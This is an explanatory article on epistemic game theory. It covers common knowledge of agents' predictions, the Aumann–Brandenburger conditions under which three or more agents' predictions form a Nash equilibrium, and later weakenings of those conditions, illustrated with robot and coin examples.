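# Common knowledge of predictive models among three or more AI agents

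## What is common knowledge of predictive models?

A group of interacting agents has common knowledge of predictive models when each agent has a model that predicts what the others will do, every agent knows what all these models are, every agent knows that every agent knows this, and so on without end. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. The idea belongs to the epistemic branch of game theory. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several parties do, and its epistemic branch studies what those parties know and believe about one another.

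Unlike the weather, an agent may be predicting you, and will act on its prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this regress of predictions about predictions as a central problem for AI agents that learn alongside one another. The regress is fairly easy to resolve with two agents but much harder with three, for reasons already visible in the definitions.

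### Games, strategies and predictions

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. For example, two delivery robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each can turn to its left or right. If both turn left or both turn right, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, they block each other and each gets 0.

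A pure strategy is a choice of a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.4. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of independent strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. In the corridor, both players turning left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both turning right. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. For any pair of pure strategies, the loser would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads or tails with equal probability.

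On the traditional view, the fifty-fifty mixture describes a real act of randomising, in which the player tosses a coin so that nobody can outguess the choice. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses another view, which had been gaining ground since the 1970s. On this view, each player chooses a definite action, and the mixture describes the other player's uncertainty about it. For example, B may have already decided on heads, while A does not know this and gives heads a probability of one half. B's "mixed strategy" is then just A's probabilities for B's action. The dispute between the two views is still open, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). The uncertainty view is the natural one here because it treats a mixed strategy as a prediction.

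A predictive model is a probability distribution over what the other agents will do, which game theorists call a conjecture. An agent is rational if its action maximises its expected payoff given its own beliefs. For example, a robot that gives probability 0.7 to the other's turning left expects a payoff of 0.7 from turning left and 0.3 from turning right, so it turns left. Rationality in this sense does not require the 0.7 to be accurate.

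Nash equilibrium is then a property of the predictions. For two agents, A and B, it means that every action with positive probability in A's model of B is a best response for B, given B's model of A, and vice versa.

### What the third agent adds

With two agents, there is exactly one prediction about each of them, so "B's strategy" can be read as A's prediction of B.

Now suppose A and B both predict a third agent, C. A gives probability 0.7 to C's turning left, and B gives it 0.4. If C's mixed strategy is supposed to be the others' uncertainty about C, no single strategy represents both predictions. Averaging them does not help. Suppose A and B are each about to meet C in the corridor, one after the other. A turns left and B turns right, and each is rational given its own model. Against the average of 0.55, B's choice would be a mistake, because turning right is worth 0.45 and turning left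 is worth 0.55. A Nash equilibrium has only one strategy per agent, so the mismatch grows with the group. Three agents hold six predictions about single other agents, and ten agents hold ninety, but an equilibrium among ten agents has only ten strategies.

The other complication concerns a single agent's model. When A faces both B and C, it has to predict combinations of their actions. A's distribution over those combinations is its joint prediction, and the part that concerns B alone, or C alone, is an individual prediction. The joint prediction determines the individual ones, but the individual ones don't determine the joint one. Suppose that in one warehouse all robots turn to the same side by custom, and A is new and doesn't know which side. In another warehouse, each robot tosses its own coin at every encounter. A's individual predictions are the same in both warehouses, with even odds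 on each side, but only in the first does A's joint prediction rule out B and C turning to different sides.

| What B and C do | A's joint prediction, shared custom | A's joint prediction, separate coins |
|---|---|---|
| Both turn left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B left, C right | 0 | 1/4 |
| B right, C left | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both turn right | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both warehouses A gives B and C each an even chance of turning left, but A may still have to act differently in the two. Suppose a shortcut stays clear only if B and C turn the same way. If A takes it, A gains 1 if it is clear and loses 2 if it is not. Waiting is worth 0. With the shared custom, A is certain to gain 1 by taking the shortcut. With the separate coins, A's expected payoff from the shortcut is half of 1 minus half of 2, or −1/2, so A should wait.

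A's prediction can correlate the actions of B and C even if they have not communicated, as long as A lacks one piece of information that bears on both. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore find independence dubious as an assumption about an agent's beliefs, though they allow that it may follow as a conclusion. Strategies in a Nash equilibrium are independent, so such correlation requires a weaker concept, correlated equilibrium. As the number of agents grows, a joint prediction quickly requires many more numbers than individual predictions do. With ten agents and two actions each, nine numbers specify all of A's individual predictions, while its joint prediction takes 511. With two agents, the individual and joint predictions are the same because A has only one other agent to predict.

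### Mutual and common knowledge

In most of this literature, an agent knows something if it assigns it probability 1. This is looser than the everyday meaning of "know", because an agent can be certain and wrong. Some authors use a stricter definition, under which an agent can know only what is true.

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class of students who each arrive knowing that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

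Let E be the fact, and let K(E) mean "every agent knows E". Mutual knowledge of E means that K(E) is true, while common knowledge of E means that K(E), K(K(E)), K(K(K(E))) and so on are all true.

The later levels of this series can make a practical difference, as an old puzzle illustrates. Three diners, Cathy, Jennifer and Mark, all have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other two faces but not their own. Everyone knows that at least one face is messy, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but the next level fails. As far as Cathy knows, her own face might be clean. If it were, Jennifer would see only one messy face, Mark's, and could not rule out that her own was clean too, in which case Mark would see no messy face. So Cathy cannot be sure that Jennifer is sure that Mark knows at least one face is messy. The cook then announces that at least one diner is messy, and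 says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped their face. Nobody wipes their face at the first or second ring. All three do at the third, because each reasons that if their own face were clean, the other two would have wiped theirs at the second. They all knew what the cook announced before he said it, but without the announcement they could not have worked out that their own faces were messy, however many times he rang the bell.

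Common knowledge also has an equivalent finite definition, which is easier to use because nobody can check an endless list item by item. An event is public if it cannot occur without every agent knowing that it has occurred. If a public event P entails E, then E is common knowledge whenever P occurs. When P occurs, everyone knows P and therefore knows E, so P also entails that everyone knows E. Since everyone knows P, everyone knows that everyone knows E, and the same step repeats without end. The student's remark, heard by the whole class, is a public event.

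Logicians define common knowledge as a fixed point, a condition that appears in its own definition. Common knowledge of E is the broadest condition X that holds exactly when everyone knows both E and X. The circularity is harmless, and under the standard axioms for knowledge this definition is equivalent to the endless series.

The philosopher David Lewis named common knowledge and gave the first full philosophical analysis of it in *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how people coordinate when each will do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs. The sociologist Morris Friedell published a mathematical treatment at about the same time. Lewis later called the term unfortunate, because there was "no assurance that it will be knowledge", or even that it would be true.

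Game theorists adopted the definition of common knowledge from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), which provides a mechanical test. We start a list with the actual situation, then keep adding situations that some agent cannot tell apart from one already on the list, until none are left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation on the finished list.

### Accurate, agreed, known and commonly known

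Agents have common knowledge of their predictive models when it is common knowledge which model each agent has. This is easy to confuse with three other properties: that the models are accurate, that they agree, and that each agent knows the others' models. None of these properties guarantees the next, and the last doesn't guarantee common knowledge.

We can call A's model of C accurate if, on the occasions when A has the same information, C turns left as often as the model implies. This standard uses frequency because, if C makes a definite choice, a probability of one half is neither true nor false of that one choice.

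By that standard, two accurate models can disagree every time. Suppose C turns left when a lamp in the loading bay is green and right when it is red, and the lamp is green half the time. A can see the lamp, so it gives left a probability of 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red. B can't see the lamp and always gives left a probability of one half. Both models match the frequencies exactly.

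Two agents can also have the same predictive model without either knowing the other's. For example, A and B may each have a record of C's last ten turns, seven of which were to the left. Each may then estimate a 0.7 probability that C will turn left next, even though A has no information that B keeps records.

Agents can know each other's predictive models without having common knowledge of them. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and so knows what he predicts she will do. He may well not know that she knows this. An example adapted from Aumann shows the difference precisely. Agents A and B are predicting what agent C will do. Four situations are equally likely, and A and B have different information about which one holds.

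| Situation | C turns | A cannot tell it from | B cannot tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | left | 3 | none |

Situation 1 is the actual one. A knows only that the situation is 1 or 2, and gives C's turning left a probability of 1/2. B knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and gives a probability of 1/3. A knows that B's probability is 1/3, because it would be the same in situation 2. B knows that A's probability is 1/2, because it is the same in all four situations. So each knows the other's prediction, and the predictions differ. But B cannot rule out situation 3, where A could not rule out situation 4, and in situation 4 B's probability would be 1. B therefore does not know that A knows B's prediction. B's prediction also fails Aumann's test for common knowledge, because the list that starts with situation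 1 grows to include all four situations, and B's probability is not the same in all of them.

In this example, A and B start from the same probabilities, a quarter for each situation, and differ only in what they have learned since, so they have a common prior. More generally, agents have a common prior if there is a single distribution from which each agent's current beliefs follow after updating on its own information. The agents need not have ever actually held that distribution as their beliefs.

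By Aumann's theorem, if A and B have a common prior and their probabilities for the same event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The proof uses the finished list of situations from Aumann's test, which divides exactly into groups of situations that A cannot tell apart. A gives the same probability to C's turning left in every group, so this is also the probability of C's turning left across the whole list. The same holds for B, and the list has only one such probability, so A's and B's probabilities are equal.

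If two agents assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 to the same event, either those probabilities are not common knowledge between them or the agents started from different priors.

John Harsanyi, whom Aumann cites, defended the assumption of a common prior by arguing that agents who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, though he thought systematic errors in reasoning might explain the disagreement. Ismail (2022) raises an objection that is harder to answer in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, which is that nobody knows how players would arrive at a common prior before they play. The assumption seems strong for agents with separate designers and training data.

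Predictive models can be common knowledge without being accurate. Suppose A and B each predict with probability 0.9 that C will turn left, and they post their predictions on a screen that all three agents can see. However, an overnight update has changed C so that it always turns right. The predictions are still common knowledge, because every agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on, even though they are inaccurate.

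## When must three agents' predictions form a Nash equilibrium?

Common knowledge of the agents' predictions, combined with a few other conditions, forces those predictions into a Nash equilibrium, though it does not make them accurate. Aumann and Brandenburger looked for the weakest conditions that guarantee an equilibrium. Their result for three or more agents requires a good deal more than their result for two, which doesn't involve common knowledge.

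If every agent is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the chosen actions form a Nash equilibrium. Each agent has picked a best response to what it believes the others are doing. Those beliefs are correct, so each action is a best response to the others' actual actions, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any number of agents. It doesn't require the agents to know that the others know their choices, or even to think the others are rational.

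### Belief systems

To make such claims precise, Aumann and Brandenburger use a belief system, an idea from John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. A belief system gives each agent a list of possible types. A type specifies the agent's action, the agent's payoffs, and the probabilities the agent assigns to the other agents' types. A situation consists of one type for each agent.

The other agents' types also include probabilities, so A's type determines what A predicts B will do, what A thinks B predicts, what A thinks B thinks A predicts, and so on. A small table can encode this infinite series of beliefs about beliefs.

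For example, suppose robots A and B must meet to hand over a parcel. Each gets 2 if both go to the north dock, 1 if both go to the south dock, and 0 if they go to different docks. Each robot has three possible types. The table shows the common prior over pairs of types, with numbers from an example by Aumann and Brandenburger.

| | B1, goes north | B2, goes south | B3, goes south |
|---|---|---|---|
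| A1, goes north | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A2, goes south | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A3, goes south | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each robot knows its own type and uses it to update the prior. Suppose the actual types are A3 and B3. A gives probability 1/2 each to B2 and B3, which both go south, so A is certain that B will go south. By the same reasoning, B is certain that A will go south. Both robots go south, both are rational, and their actions form a Nash equilibrium.

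However, A thinks there is an even chance that B is irrational. It gives probability 1/2 to B's being type B2, which thinks A is equally likely to go to either dock. That type expects a payoff of 1 from going north and 1/2 from going south, yet it goes south. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to argue against the common belief that Nash equilibrium requires common knowledge of rationality.

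Aumann and Brandenburger compare a belief system to a computer's disk operating system, because it keeps things organised but doesn't recommend anything to the agents. Some critics objected that an agent has no freedom to choose if the situation already includes its action. The reply is that the agent may do whatever it likes, and if it acted differently, the situation would be a different one. The three-agent proof uses the fact that each agent's action is part of its own type, so an agent always knows its own action.

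### Two agents

Agents usually can only predict what the others have chosen. By Theorem A, if two agents mutually know both agents' payoffs, that both are rational, and what each predicts about the other, then their predictions form a Nash equilibrium.

The handover game shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose A predicts that B is equally likely to go to either dock. North is worth 1 to A and south 1/2, so A goes north if it is rational. B knows A's prediction and payoffs, and knows that A is rational, so B is certain that A will go north, and B's best response is to go north too. But A knows that B is certain of this and that B is rational, so A must be certain that B will go north. This contradicts A's original prediction, so the two robots can't meet the conditions while A holds it.

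In the general proof, "north" stands for any action by B to which A's prediction assigns positive probability.

A also gives probability 1 to three facts: what B's payoffs are, that B is rational, and what B predicts about A. Events of probability 1 rule out only possibilities whose total probability is zero, so they must be compatible with any event of positive probability. The belief system therefore contains a situation in which B goes north, is rational, has those payoffs and makes that prediction. In that situation, north is a best response to B's prediction.

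Whether north is a best response depends only on the payoffs and the prediction, which are the same in the actual situation. So north is also a best response there, whether or not B goes north. The same argument applies to every action that either agent thinks the other might take, so the predictions form a Nash equilibrium.

If the agents' predictions are mutual knowledge, they must be the predictions the agents actually hold, even though "know" means only "assign probability 1" and an agent can be certain of something false. A could be certain that B holds a prediction that B does not hold, but this would not be mutual knowledge, because B would also have to be certain of holding it, and no agent can be wrong about its own predictions.

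In the handover game, only three pairs of predictions pass the test. Either each robot is certain the other will go north, each is certain the other will go south, or each gives probability 1/3 to the other going north. In the last case, the expected value of going north is 2 × 1/3 and that of going south is 1 × 2/3. These are equal, so both docks are best responses.

Common knowledge plays a smaller part than game theorists had expected. Tan and Werlang derived the two-agent result in 1988 by assuming that payoffs, predictions and rationality were common knowledge. Aumann wrote in 1987 that players must have common knowledge of whatever model describes them, or the analysis would be incoherent. He and Brandenburger withdrew that claim in the 1995 paper.

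### Why observers of the same agent must agree

With a third agent, C, both A and B predict what C will do. The two-agent argument can show that any action A or B thinks C might take is a best response for C. But if A and B assign different probabilities to C's actions, their predictions do not give the single strategy for C that a Nash equilibrium requires.

Aumann's agreement theorem removes this obstacle when A and B have a common prior and their predictions about C are common knowledge. Averaging either agent's prediction over the finished list of situations in Aumann's test then gives the same number, so the predictions can't differ.

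Suppose, for example, that the prior gives the list a total probability of 0.8. A's information divides the list into groups with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, while B's divides it into two groups of 0.4 each. If A assigns probability 0.7 to C turning left in both of its groups, the situations on the list in which C turns left have a prior probability of 0.14 + 0.42 = 0.56. If B assigns probability 0.4 in both of its groups, those same situations have a prior probability of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. A and B share the same prior, so the two totals can't both be right.

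Aumann published the theorem "with some diffidence" because he considered it mathematically trivial once one had the right framework. He stated it for two people, but the calculation works for any number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Cave with extending it to three agents in 1983.

So if three agents have a common prior and common knowledge of their individual predictions, any two of them must make the same prediction about the third. These predictions still may not form a Nash equilibrium, because strategies in a Nash equilibrium are independent, and A may expect B's and C's actions to be correlated, as in the warehouse where all robots turn to the same side by custom.

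### Three or more agents

Theorem B, the result for three or more agents, has four conditions:

- The agents have a common prior.
- They mutually know one another's payoffs.
- They mutually know that all of them are rational.
- Their joint predictions are common knowledge.

The prior must also assign positive probability to the last three conditions all holding at once. Then all observers of an agent make the same individual prediction about it, and these shared predictions form a Nash equilibrium.

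The first step is to consider only the event *F* that the joint predictions are common knowledge. Let *Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) be the probability under the prior, given *F*, that A does *a*, B does *b* and C does *c*.

Whenever *F* occurs and A turns left, A knows both facts. It knows its own action, and it knows that *F* has occurred because anything that is commonly known is also known to be commonly known. A's joint prediction is the same throughout *F*. So, by the same averaging as in the agreement theorem, the probability of any combination of actions by B and C, given *F* and given that A turns left, equals the probability that A's joint prediction assigns to it.

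Now take the situations in *F* in which A turns right. The probability of each combination must again equal A's joint prediction, which hasn't changed. So within *F*, A's action carries no information about what B and C do:

*Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *Q*(*a*) × *Q*(*b*, *c*).

It also follows that A's joint prediction is *Q*(*b*, *c*).

The same reasoning for B shows that B's action is independent of the pair formed by A's and C's actions, so

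*Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *Q*(*b*) × *Q*(*a*, *c*).

Adding this up over all of A's actions gives *Q*(*b*, *c*) = *Q*(*b*) × *Q*(*c*). Putting that into the equation for A gives

*Q*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *Q*(*a*) × *Q*(*b*) × *Q*(*c*).

So A's joint prediction is *Q*(*b*) × *Q*(*c*), and B's is *Q*(*a*) × *Q*(*c*). A and B therefore make the same individual prediction about C, *Q*(*c*). Likewise, any two agents make the same prediction about the third, and every joint prediction is a product of individual ones.

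The rest of the proof follows the two-agent argument. If an action of C's has positive probability under *Q*(*c*), A thinks C might take it. A knows C's payoffs and joint prediction, and knows that C is rational, so the action must be a best response to that prediction, which is *Q*(*a*) × *Q*(*b*). The same holds for A's and B's actions, so *Q*(*a*), *Q*(*b*) and *Q*(*c*) form a Nash equilibrium. The independence step also works one agent at a time for larger groups.

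The warehouse with the shared custom helps to explain why common knowledge of predictions can produce independence. A, the newcomer, expects B and C to turn the same way but doesn't know which. B knows the custom. If the custom is left, B is certain that C will turn left, and if it is right, B is certain that C will turn right. Since A doesn't know the custom, it doesn't know which prediction B holds. The joint predictions are therefore not mutually known, let alone commonly known.

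This holds beyond the example. If agents with a common prior see B's and C's actions as correlated, B's own action gives B information about C, so B's prediction about C varies with what B does. A is unsure what B will do, so it must also be unsure what B predicts. A could learn B's prediction only by learning enough about the custom to remove the correlation.

The conclusion also simplifies joint predictions, because the individual predictions determine them. In the earlier case of ten agents, a joint prediction takes nine numbers instead of 511.

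The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the theorem assumes that the agents' choices are independent under the prior, although Aumann and Brandenburger derive independence from the other conditions. They also give a variant that assumes independence. In this variant, the predictions form a Nash equilibrium if the agents mutually know their payoffs and rationality, and also mutually know that all observers of each agent share one prediction about it and treat the agents as independent. The variant needs neither a common prior nor common knowledge. They thought it of limited interest because it assumes shared predictions and independence, both of which can fail once there is a third agent.

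### Limits of the theorems

The conditions of both theorems are sufficient but not necessary. Agents can reach a Nash equilibrium by accident, without knowing much about one another. For example, two robots with faulty sensors may both turn left in the corridor because each mistakes the other for a parked trolley.

Aumann and Brandenburger prove a partial converse, that for any Nash equilibrium there is a belief system in which the conditions hold and the agents' predictions match that equilibrium. In this system, each agent has one type for every action it might take in the equilibrium, and all its types make the same prediction about the others. So the conditions don't favour some equilibria over others. In the handover game, they are compatible with certainty of north, certainty of south and the prediction of 1/3.

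The theorem's conditions also guarantee only that the predictions form an equilibrium, not that the actions do. Suppose the conditions hold and each robot gives probability 1/3 to the other's going north. Both docks are then equally good for both robots, so A may rationally go north while B rationally goes south. They miss each other, and their actions are not an equilibrium. Their own predictions imply a probability of 4/9 that they go to different docks. Verifying every condition therefore wouldn't establish whether the parcel would change hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors, including Bicchieri and Rubinstein, doubt for this reason that Nash equilibrium predicts behaviour.

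Nor do the conditions make the predictions accurate, because a common prior need not match real frequencies.

Polak's *Epistemic Conditions for Bayesian Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* shows that in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions imply common knowledge of rationality, even though both theorems assume only mutual knowledge of it. For three agents, the proof already establishes that throughout *F* all agents keep the same joint predictions and, with probability 1, choose best responses to them. So when *F* occurs, it is common knowledge that everyone is acting rationally.

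Agents who meet the conditions also know that their predictions form an equilibrium, although they may not know that the others know it.

The most serious gap is the lack of an explanation for how agents would come to meet the conditions. Aumann and Brandenburger don't try to give one, and call their approach purely descriptive: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." In the games they study, all agents choose at once without seeing what the others choose, and critics since Tan and Werlang have asked how such agents could know so much about each other. One answer is that the knowledge comes from history or culture, which is most plausible for coordination problems such as which side of a corridor to use. In *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, Dekel and Gul are unpersuaded by epistemic justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because of their concerns about the common prior.

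Aumann and Brandenburger call knowledge of what others will do "undoubtedly a strong assumption", and then ask whether anyone can know what others think. They answer with the example of the car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics and therefore knows what he predicts about her. They suggest that the same might happen between insurance companies and customers, or wherever people belong to well-defined economic groups, but they offer the example only to show that such knowledge is possible.

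The story also has only two people, who need only mutual knowledge of their predictions. The buyer's familiarity with the statistics could help provide that. Suppose a lender must also decide whether to finance the car. The salesman now needs a joint prediction about the buyer and the lender, including how likely the buyer is to bargain hard if the loan falls through. The buyer couldn't learn that prediction from statistics on bargaining alone. Even if she knew it, Theorem B would require all three people's joint predictions to be common knowledge among them, and all three to have a common prior.

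Aumann and Brandenburger give counterexamples showing that these extra requirements cannot simply be dropped. However, *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) credits Barelli, Hellman, and Bach and Tsakas with versions of the results that need less common knowledge.

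## Which of those conditions can be weakened?

Theorem B requires a common prior and common knowledge of the agents' joint predictions, and both are hard to satisfy. Aumann and Brandenburger tested whether weaker conditions would suffice. In their small games, Rowena chooses a row of a payoff table, Colin chooses a column, and Matt chooses which of two tables applies, west or east. Each game relaxes one condition, and in each the predictions fail to form a Nash equilibrium.

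In all three examples, everyone who predicts an agent makes the same individual prediction about it, so the trouble doesn't come from two agents disagreeing about the third.

### Common knowledge of individual predictions only

Common knowledge of the individual predictions is not enough, even though an equilibrium consists of one strategy per agent, as the following game shows. Rowena chooses U or D, Colin chooses L or R, and Matt chooses W or E. Each cell gives the payoffs to Rowena, Colin and Matt, in that order.

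| | L and W | R and W | L and E | R and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The common prior gives probability 1/4 to each of the four cells in which all three get 1. Nobody can get more than 1 in this game, so everyone is rational in all four cells, and this is common knowledge. The individual predictions are also common knowledge, because every agent gives probability 1/2 to each action of every other agent in all four cells. For example, Colin is equally likely to choose L or R whether Rowena chooses U or D.

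Rowena's joint prediction is another matter. When she chooses U, she is certain that Colin and Matt will choose either L and W or R and E, so U is worth 1 to her. If Colin and Matt acted independently, each of the four columns would have probability 1/4, and her expected payoffs would be:

- from U, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2
- from D, (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3/4

Against independent strategies she should therefore always choose D, so the three half-and-half strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. (If D paid her 1 instead of 0 in the last column, she would have even more reason to choose it.)

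Colin and Matt don't know Rowena's joint prediction, because it changes with her action. When she chooses D, she expects either R and W or L and E. Under the prior, the actions of any two agents are independent, so an auditor who compared the agents two at a time would miss the correlation, which appears only when all three are considered together.

### Mutual knowledge of joint predictions

In the next example, the joint predictions are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. Rowena and Colin play matching pennies for a payoff of 1, which Rowena wins if the coins match. Matt's choice doesn't affect them. He always gets 2 if he chooses E. If he chooses W, he gets 3 when the coins match and nothing when they differ.

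In the game's only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, so the coins match with probability 1/2. W is then worth 1.5 to Matt, so he chooses E.

Suppose there are three boxes of situations. Rowena and Colin always know which box they are in, but Matt knows only his own type. The table gives the prior probability of each case and Matt's type in that case. The number after W distinguishes types that all choose W.

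| | Coins match | Coins differ |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 18/52, type W1 | 18/52, type E1 |
| Box 2 | 6/52, type W2 | 6/52, type W1 |
| Box 3 | 2/52, type W3 | 2/52, type W2 |

The coins can match in two equally likely ways and differ in two equally likely ways, so in every box Rowena and Colin each think the other's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails.

Suppose the coins match in box 2, so that Matt is type W2. As far as he knows, he could also be in box 3 with coins that differ. The prior odds of a match are 6 to 2, so he gives probability 3/8 to each way of matching and 1/8 to each way of differing. His expected payoff is 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 from W and 2 from E, so he rationally chooses W. His individual predictions are still half and half, since 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

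Rowena and Colin know they are in box 2 and that Matt must be type W1 or W2. Type W1 favours a match by 18 to 6, the same ratio as type W2, so they know Matt's joint prediction. Matt knows he is in box 2 or box 3. In both boxes Rowena and Colin are certain that he will choose W, so he knows their joint predictions too. All three are rational in every case in the table, which makes their rationality common knowledge. But the individual predictions are half-and-half for Rowena, half-and-half for Colin and W for Matt, and in the only equilibrium Matt chooses E.

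Knowledge fails at the next level, because Rowena doesn't know that Matt knows her prediction. She thinks there is an even chance that he is type W1. A Matt of that type gives probability 3/4 to box 1, where she would think him equally likely to choose W or E.

Adding more boxes delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If each new box has a third of the probability of the one before, Matt's odds stay at 3 to 1. Matt is the only agent who can confuse boxes, and he confuses only neighbouring ones, so each extra level of "knows that" reaches at most one more box along the row. Four boxes allow two levels of mutual knowledge, five allow three, and so on for any finite number. Common knowledge covers every level, so it always reaches the ends of the row, where the predictions differ.

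The ends matter because of the common prior. The coins match half the time in every box, so Matt's probability of a match must average 1/2 across all his types. Types W1 and W2 give it 3/4, and W3 gives it 1. Type E1, which is certain that the coins differ, makes up for them:

18/52 × 0 + 24/52 × 3/4 + 8/52 × 3/4 + 2/52 × 1 = 1/2.

If Matt's joint prediction were common knowledge, no type like E1 could exist to lower the average, so he could not hold that prediction.

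Two agents can disagree about a third if they have only finitely many levels of mutual knowledge, as Aumann and Brandenburger note, drawing on work by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. When they disagree, there is no candidate for the equilibrium.

### No common prior

The last example uses the same game without the boxes. Rowena and Colin each expect the other's coin to be fair and are certain that Matt will choose W. Matt again gives probability 3/4 to a match. Each agent's joint prediction is the same in every situation, so all the joint predictions are common knowledge, and so is everyone's rationality. The individual predictions agree but are not an equilibrium.

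The agents cannot have a common prior. Whichever side Rowena shows, she assigns probability 1/2 to a match, so any prior consistent with her beliefs must also assign it 1/2. Any prior consistent with Matt's beliefs must assign it 3/4.

This would be a fairly ordinary situation. Matt might have learned about Rowena and Colin from old records, made when both based their actions on the same signal. Rowena and Colin might know that he uses those records and consider them out of date, while he considers them a good guide. All of this could be common knowledge among the three without anyone changing their mind.

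Aumann and Brandenburger add that rationality and payoffs must be mutual knowledge, and that it isn't enough for the agents to be rational and know their own payoffs. If A and B are certain that C will do something foolish, their prediction about C can't be part of an equilibrium, even if C acts sensibly. The same is true if they expect the foolish action because they are wrong about C's payoffs.

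### Assuming independence

In each example, at least one agent's joint prediction treats the other two agents' actions as correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's Remark 7.1, a variant of Theorem B, rules this out by assuming independence and agreement directly.

The two-agent proof then also works for three or more agents, because everyone knows each agent's payoffs, that the agent is rational, and that its joint prediction is the product of the shared individual predictions. In the last example, Matt would have to lower his probability of a match from 3/4 to 1/2, and would then choose E.

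Lederman's *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection* requires fewer agents to know these things. Agreement must still hold across the whole group, but for each agent, only one other agent must know its joint prediction and payoffs, that it is rational, and that it treats the others as independent. With three agents, A could know these things about B, B about C, and C about A.

The variant is useful where something other than the agents' reasoning ensures independence. For example, engineers might give each robot its own source of random numbers and tell all the robots so. But each robot must also believe that the others act independently, and a robot that is unsure which software version the others are running may reasonably expect their actions to be correlated.

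### Fewer bets

In the example without a common prior, Rowena and Matt could make a bet in which Matt pays her 5 if the coins differ and she pays him 3 if they match. Matt expects to gain 3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 5 = 1. Rowena expects to gain 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 3 = 1. Both are happy to bet, although one can win only what the other loses.

*Correlated-belief equilibrium* (Tsakas, 2016) cites a theorem by Yossi Feinberg that agents have a common prior if and only if there is no such bet that they would all accept.

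Under this test, a common prior has to exclude bets on what someone believes as well as bets on coins, even when nobody can settle the bet. In Tsakas's example, Bob pays Ann one unit if she thinks Carol is more than 50 per cent likely to choose L, and Ann pays Bob one unit otherwise. Nobody can settle this bet, because only Ann knows what she thinks and she has a reason to lie.

*Consistency of beliefs and epistemic conditions for Nash and correlated equilibria* (Barelli, 2009) therefore replaced the common prior with a weaker condition, action-consistency, which excludes only bets that the agents' actions can settle. Everyone's predictions about actions must follow from one distribution, but their beliefs about one another's beliefs need not. For example, A and B may disagree about how confident C is that A will turn left, provided that their predictions about who turns where follow from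 that distribution. Barelli derived Nash equilibrium from this condition while requiring less common knowledge than Aumann and Brandenburger did.

Action-consistency doesn't help with the last example, since anyone who sees the two coins can settle Rowena's bet with Matt. For a designer, it is still considerably better than the common prior, because every bet that action-consistency excludes can be settled from a record of what the agents did, while many bets that a common prior excludes depend on what is going on inside the agents.

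Tsakas weakened the condition further, excluding only bets on what a single agent does. Rowena, Colin and Matt meet this condition, because the observers of each coin all give it even odds. But the condition no longer guarantees a Nash equilibrium. It leads to what Tsakas calls a correlated-belief equilibrium, in which each agent is right about every other agent taken singly and chooses a best response to its joint prediction, which may wrongly treat their actions as correlated. This is the same as a Nash equilibrium when there are only two agents. A group of three also has to check its predictions about combinations of actions, because these can allow bets even when the predictions about each agent are consistent.

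### Common knowledge between pairs

Common knowledge in a whole group usually requires something like a public announcement. *Pairwise epistemic conditions for Nash equilibrium* (Bach and Tsakas, 2014) replaces it with common knowledge within certain pairs. Suppose we draw the agents as points and link two of them if each one's joint prediction is common knowledge between the two. Linked agents must also be action-consistent with each other. The links must form a biconnected graph, but they don't have to join every pair. In a biconnected graph, all the agents are connected, directly or through others, and stay connected if we remove any one of them.

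The agents that predict a given agent must be connected by a route that doesn't pass through that agent. Suppose A is linked to B, and B to C, but A and C aren't linked. A and B must agree about C, and B and C must agree about A. But A and C can disagree about B, because the only route between them runs through B.

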